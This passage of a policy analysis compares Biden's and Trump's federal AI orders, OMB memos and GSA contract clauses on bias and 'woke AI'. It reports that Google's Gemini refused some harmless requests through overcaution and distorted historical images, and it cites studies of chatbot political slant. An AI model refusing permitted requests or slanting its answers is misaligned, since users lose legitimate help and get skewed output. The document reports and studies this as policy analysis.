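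The clause on harmful content also had very little time to take effect. OMB dated the memo 24 September but released it on 3 October, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to meet the requirements for such systems by 1 December. For other AI contracts, including those for an ordinary office chatbot, the memo applied only if the agency sought bids or exercised an option to renew at least 180 days after OMB issued it. Counted from the memo's date, that period ended on 23 March 2025, eleven days before OMB replaced the memo on 3 April. Some agencies may have adopted the terms early, but OMB can have required the clause in only a few chatbot contracts.

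### Voluntary guidance that could harden

In July 2024, NIST published the final version of the generative AI profile that Biden had ordered in section 4.1(a)(i)(A). The profile was advice for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI, and no developer had to follow it. It listed "harmful bias and homogenization" among 12 risks and suggested, among many other steps, benchmark tests for stereotyping and hateful content in a model's output. As an example of bias, NIST noted that image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges tended to under-represent women and racial minorities. A developer who followed the advice might well change who appears in a model's images, so the profile is closer to the critics' idea of woke AI than anything in section 4.2(a).

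Cruz doubted that such guidance would stay voluntary, and he had some grounds, because NIST's advice could become a condition of doing business with the government. OMB had encouraged agencies to put NIST standards into contracts, and it drew the bias category in its purchasing memo from NIST's profile. A footnote explained that the category included "disparaging or stereotyping content" and weaker performance in languages other than English.

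Cruz could also have cited Section 4.3(a). In it, Biden told the Homeland Security secretary to incorporate NIST's general AI risk framework, "as appropriate", into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. He then told officials to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", by regulation or other means. One aim of the NIST framework is to manage harmful bias, so some bias management could have become compulsory for, say, an electricity company. But the guidelines were about safety and security, the duty would have fallen on infrastructure operators, and no such mandate was in force when Trump revoked the order.

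The health department's nondiscrimination rule of May 2024 is based on section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, not on Biden's AI order, so revoking the order did not remove the rule's authority. The rule requires hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools they use in patient care, including AI, rely on race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The department had proposed a version with a provision on clinical algorithms in August 2022, more than a year before Biden signed the order.

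### What OMB kept in April 2025

The revocation did not cancel the OMB memos either. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that Trump ended the order without addressing what agencies had already done under it. OMB then issued two replacements dated 3 April 2025, M-25-21 on the use of AI and M-25-22 on purchasing. A law firm's client alert, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, explains that they rescinded both Biden memos. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, attributed slow adoption of AI to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

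The new memo on agencies' use of AI helps show which parts of Biden's policy the Trump administration objected to and which it was content to keep. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces OMB's promise of "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". OMB's detailed rules still required agencies to run minimum checks and stop using AI that failed to comply, but removed the language on equity.

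| Subject | Biden memo, March 2024 | Trump memo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Separate practice on equity, fairness and algorithmic discrimination | Impact assessment covers civil rights and plans to mitigate harms "such as unlawful discrimination" |
| Differences between groups | Test for gaps in performance and mitigate harmful ones | No specific test |
| Protected traits | Document their use and look for proxies | Describe any such information in the data |
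| Chief AI Officer | Carry out the equity order's AI duty; promote equity and inclusion | No equity duties |
| Oversight board | Includes civil rights and equity officials | Includes civil rights officials |
| Consultation | Affected communities, including underserved ones | Feedback from users and the public |
| Appeals | Human review, where practicable | Human review, when appropriate |

The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that OMB also merged Biden's separate risk categories into a single class of "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst found that the two memos cover largely the same systems, although OMB dropped election infrastructure and many education tools from the uses presumed to be high-impact. They name the "deprioritization of bias and equity issues" as one of the two biggest changes, but are more struck by how much stayed the same.

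Their emphasis on continuity is fair when it comes to structure, but the loss of the group performance test matters more than they suggest. An agency that never compares error rates may not notice that its fraud software wrongly flags three times as many honest people in one group as in another. The agency would still have to monitor the system for violations of civil rights law, but it could choose how to look for them.

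OMB also kept imposing requirements on vendors through contracts. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, M-25-22 requires contracts to comply with the minimum practices for high-impact AI and to let agencies monitor a system's performance and risks. A company selling high-impact AI can therefore still face questions about unlawful discrimination. Trump relied on federal purchasing again that July when he wrote his own rules for chatbots.

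## The 2025 order on "woke AI" and the question of what chatbots say

Trump explains most fully what he means by woke AI in his order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". This section therefore starts with that order to test the last of the four claims, that Biden's order made AI systems produce woke answers and images.

### What Trump's order covers

In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, Trump counted four things as DEI in AI: hiding or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating which races and sexes appear in a model's output, incorporating concepts such as critical race theory and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. Only discrimination clearly overlaps with what Biden wanted agencies to prevent. The item on concepts is the hardest to apply because Trump did not say whether a chatbot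 "incorporates" systemic racism when it explains the idea to a student, or only when it assumes the idea is true.

He told agencies to buy a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, only if its developer follows two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". This principle also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

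The order's rules apply only to federal purchasing, and Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how privately sold AI models work. He told OMB to allow for technical limitations and to make exceptions for national security systems. Vendors could be open about ideological judgments by disclosing, for example, a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer writes. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

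In the 2025 order, Trump named neither Biden nor Biden's AI order. The only earlier order he cited was his own, from December 2020, on trustworthy AI in government. He came closest to blaming a rule when he wrote that an unnamed model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy. He did not say who had set those requirements.

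Biden's equity passages dealt mainly with decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or food assistance, while Trump was mainly concerned with the text and images a model produces. An agency could follow all of Biden's rules on benefit software and still buy a chatbot that distorts history, or buy a neutral chatbot and still run a fraud detector that wrongly flags one racial group three times as often as another. The two presidents were mostly regulating different things, although Michigan Public (2025), carrying an NPR report, fairly described the politics when it called Trump's approach "a striking reversal" of Biden's. Their concerns overlap in a few places, chiefly Biden's advice on harmful output from generative AI and the contract terms that OMB wrote in 2024.

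### Google's Gemini images

The unnamed model was almost certainly Google's Gemini. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to the chatbot that generated images of people, and users soon found that it depicted American Founding Fathers as Black and Asian men. Google paused the feature on 22 February after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

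The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan described two faults in Gemini. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request set in a particular historical period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. That may explain another of Trump's examples, a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people. A headline on Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* also attributes that refusal to Gemini.

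Raghavan mentioned no law, executive order or request from officials. This is weak evidence by itself, since a company facing criticism might not disclose that the government had pressured it. The timing is stronger evidence. When Google launched the feature, Biden's order was three months old. OMB had not yet issued its first memo, NIST would not publish its generative AI profile until July, and the reporting duty on developers concerned security. No requirement in force under the order covered whom Google's images should depict. Developers had also been making this kind of adjustment before the order. OpenAI announced in July 2022, fifteen months before Biden signed it, that it had changed its DALL-E 2 image generator to show more diverse people when a prompt did not specify race or gender.

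David Sacks, the technology investor who later became Trump's AI adviser, was one of the loudest critics of the images. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) quotes him as saying at the time that Gemini could not give accurate answers "because it's been so programmed with diversity and inclusion". Sacks was blaming Google's engineers. His explanation broadly agrees with Raghavan's account of deliberate tuning, but Sacks thought the aim itself was wrong, while Raghavan regarded the result as a mistake in execution.

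After leaving his White House post, Sacks told a Politico podcast that Biden's 2023 order had promoted DEI values in AI models, and he pointed to the Gemini images, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*. The order did contain equity language, as he said, but he did not explain how it had influenced Google's image generator.

Two opinion pieces tried to link Biden's order to what AI products produce. The Blaze wrote that the order had "influenced at least one major AI company", but relied on a Google paper from early 2023, months before Biden signed the order. The Federalist had better evidence, a Google paper on Gemini that reportedly mentioned the order. Such a mention suggests that Google's staff knew about the order and wanted to appear in line with it, but does not show that they altered any images because of it.

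There is no known case of a developer changing what a chatbot says, or what an image generator draws, because of the 2023 order. Informal pressure is hard to rule out, but if the Biden White House did influence Google, it was more likely through the voluntary commitments that Google and six other companies made in July 2023, before the order. Those commitments included research on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". Congressional investigators have powers to look for better evidence than columnists can find, and The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* reported subpoenas to Amazon, Google and other companies that covered past efforts to "advance equity" in AI.

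### Political slant in chatbots

Critics of woke AI also complain more broadly that chatbots lean left on political questions. Researchers had found evidence for this before October 2023. That January, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, in *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from voting-advice websites and a political orientation test. Its answers were environmentalist and left-libertarian, and closest to those of Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. In August, Motoki and colleagues, in *More Human than Human*, asked ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly, first without a role and then while it imitated a Democrat or a Republican. For the United States, the answers it gave without a role were much closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican.

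Biden's order therefore did not create the slant. It could have made the slant worse, but showing that would require running the same test on models from before and after the order, and separating the order's effect from that of developers' other changes.

According to the website Rude Vulture, Sacks himself attributed chatbots' political bias to the politics of technology company staff, DEI programmes, and biased training data, including Wikipedia's choice of trusted sources. He also worried about laws on algorithmic discrimination, but the other causes he listed would explain a left-leaning chatbot even without Biden's order.

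More recent measurements suggest that the slant persisted but varied between products. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Across some 180,000 judgments, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, a view that many Democrats shared. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant. Because the study measured perceptions, an accurate answer that suited one party could count as slanted.

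Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, used a different design. It gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing from opposing sides, such as a case for the Democratic approach to healthcare and a case for the Republican one, and scored whether the two answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Anthropic's two models 94 and 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 89, and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic was ranking its competitors and used one of its own models as the grader, so the exact order deserves some caution. The spread is still informative because the models' scores differed by up to 31 points even though the companies all operated under the same federal policy.

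### The risk framework that Trump wanted rewritten

Trump released the AI Action Plan on the day he signed his order. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan called for removing references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from a Biden-era risk framework. Tech Policy Press identified the framework as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the dangers of AI.

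NIST published that framework in January 2023, nine months before the order. In section 2(d) of the Federal Register text, Biden listed it among the "important steps that have already been taken". He gave it more weight by telling NIST to write a companion for generative AI, but he did not create it. The Trump administration kept using it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed asking AI contractors for documentation consistent with the framework.

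### Whether rules against discrimination can force false answers

The best argument for connecting Biden's concern with Trump's is that a rule about decisions can become a rule about what a model reports. Trump made this argument in his 11 December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Sacks made the same argument in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, where he accused Democratic states of trying to make developers add a "DEI layer" to their models.

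Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and 5 in every 100 applicants from one group and 10 in every 100 from another will default. An accurate model will estimate an average risk of 5 percent for the first group and 10 percent for the second, and a bank that rejects risky applicants will reject a larger share of the second group. A developer who fears a lawsuit over that gap could lower the second group's estimates to an average of 7 percent. The approval rates would move closer together, but the developer would know that the second group's estimates were too low.

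A writer in Tech Policy Press replied that Trump had manufactured a conflict between civil rights law and truthful output, and that his real target was disparate-impact liability. The Colorado law supports part of this reply. Trump quoted its phrase "differential treatment or impact" but left out the preceding word, "unlawful". Under ordinary disparate-impact doctrine, a bank with a sound business reason can keep an accurate model despite unequal results, so the law would not require the false 7 percent. Correcting for bias can also make a model more truthful. If the bank's model wrongly put the second group's risk at 15 percent because it was trained on very few of those borrowers, a check for disparities might reveal the error.

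A cautious developer may still adjust a system's results to avoid a disparity, much as New Haven discarded its exam results. But that worry does little to support the charge against Biden's order, whose binding checks for disparities applied to the government's own systems. It is even less relevant to chatbots, because a rule about loan approvals gives developers no reason to make an image generator depict George Washington as Black.

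In the December text, Trump described Biden's order as his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry", but he made the complaint about ideology only against the states.

### Whether Trump's order imposes views of its own

Critics of the 2025 order accuse Trump of doing what he accused Biden of. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order*, asked whether the government would ban Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, which he said had been "deliberately engineered to give politically charged answers". If not, he argued, the order was designed to discriminate against one viewpoint. xAI had won a Pentagon contract about a week before Trump signed the order. EPIC, the privacy group that had welcomed Biden's equity order, objected that nobody had defined "ideological neutrality" and that this would let an administration press developers to adjust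 their models to its politics.

Defenders answer that the order protects facts. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, dismissed the censorship complaint in advance, saying the aim was to base government AI on "factual, unbiased data". Defenders can also say that Trump left the private market alone and that any buyer may decide what to buy. This is a good defense of the truth-seeking principle, which hardly anyone opposes, but a less convincing one of the neutrality principle, since DEI was the only dogma Trump named. Trump's terms could also affect the chatbots that the public uses, just as the 2024 terms on "toxic" content could have.

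Officials have since narrowed the neutrality principle. OMB's guidance, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, appeared on 11 December 2025, the same day as the order on state laws. Russell Vought, OMB's director, repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
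- summary documents about the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of political bias tests, but they don't have to. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

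GSA then spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than Trump's order in one respect, because it banned deliberate partisan judgments without the order's exception for those a user requests or can see. Companies objected, and GSA backed down in two stages. Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June revision, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the final version.

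| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | No favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favouring "ideological dogmas" | No such ban |
| Main duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
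| Cost of removing the system | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays up to a cap, after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Vendor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded to the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean "very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording still gave officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though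 less than the earlier drafts did.

The Pentagon has kept closer to Trump's original language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memo on 20 October that made compliance with both principles mandatory and supplied template contract terms to enforce them. Contracting staff can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, so how neutral a military chatbot has to be will depend partly on who writes the contract.
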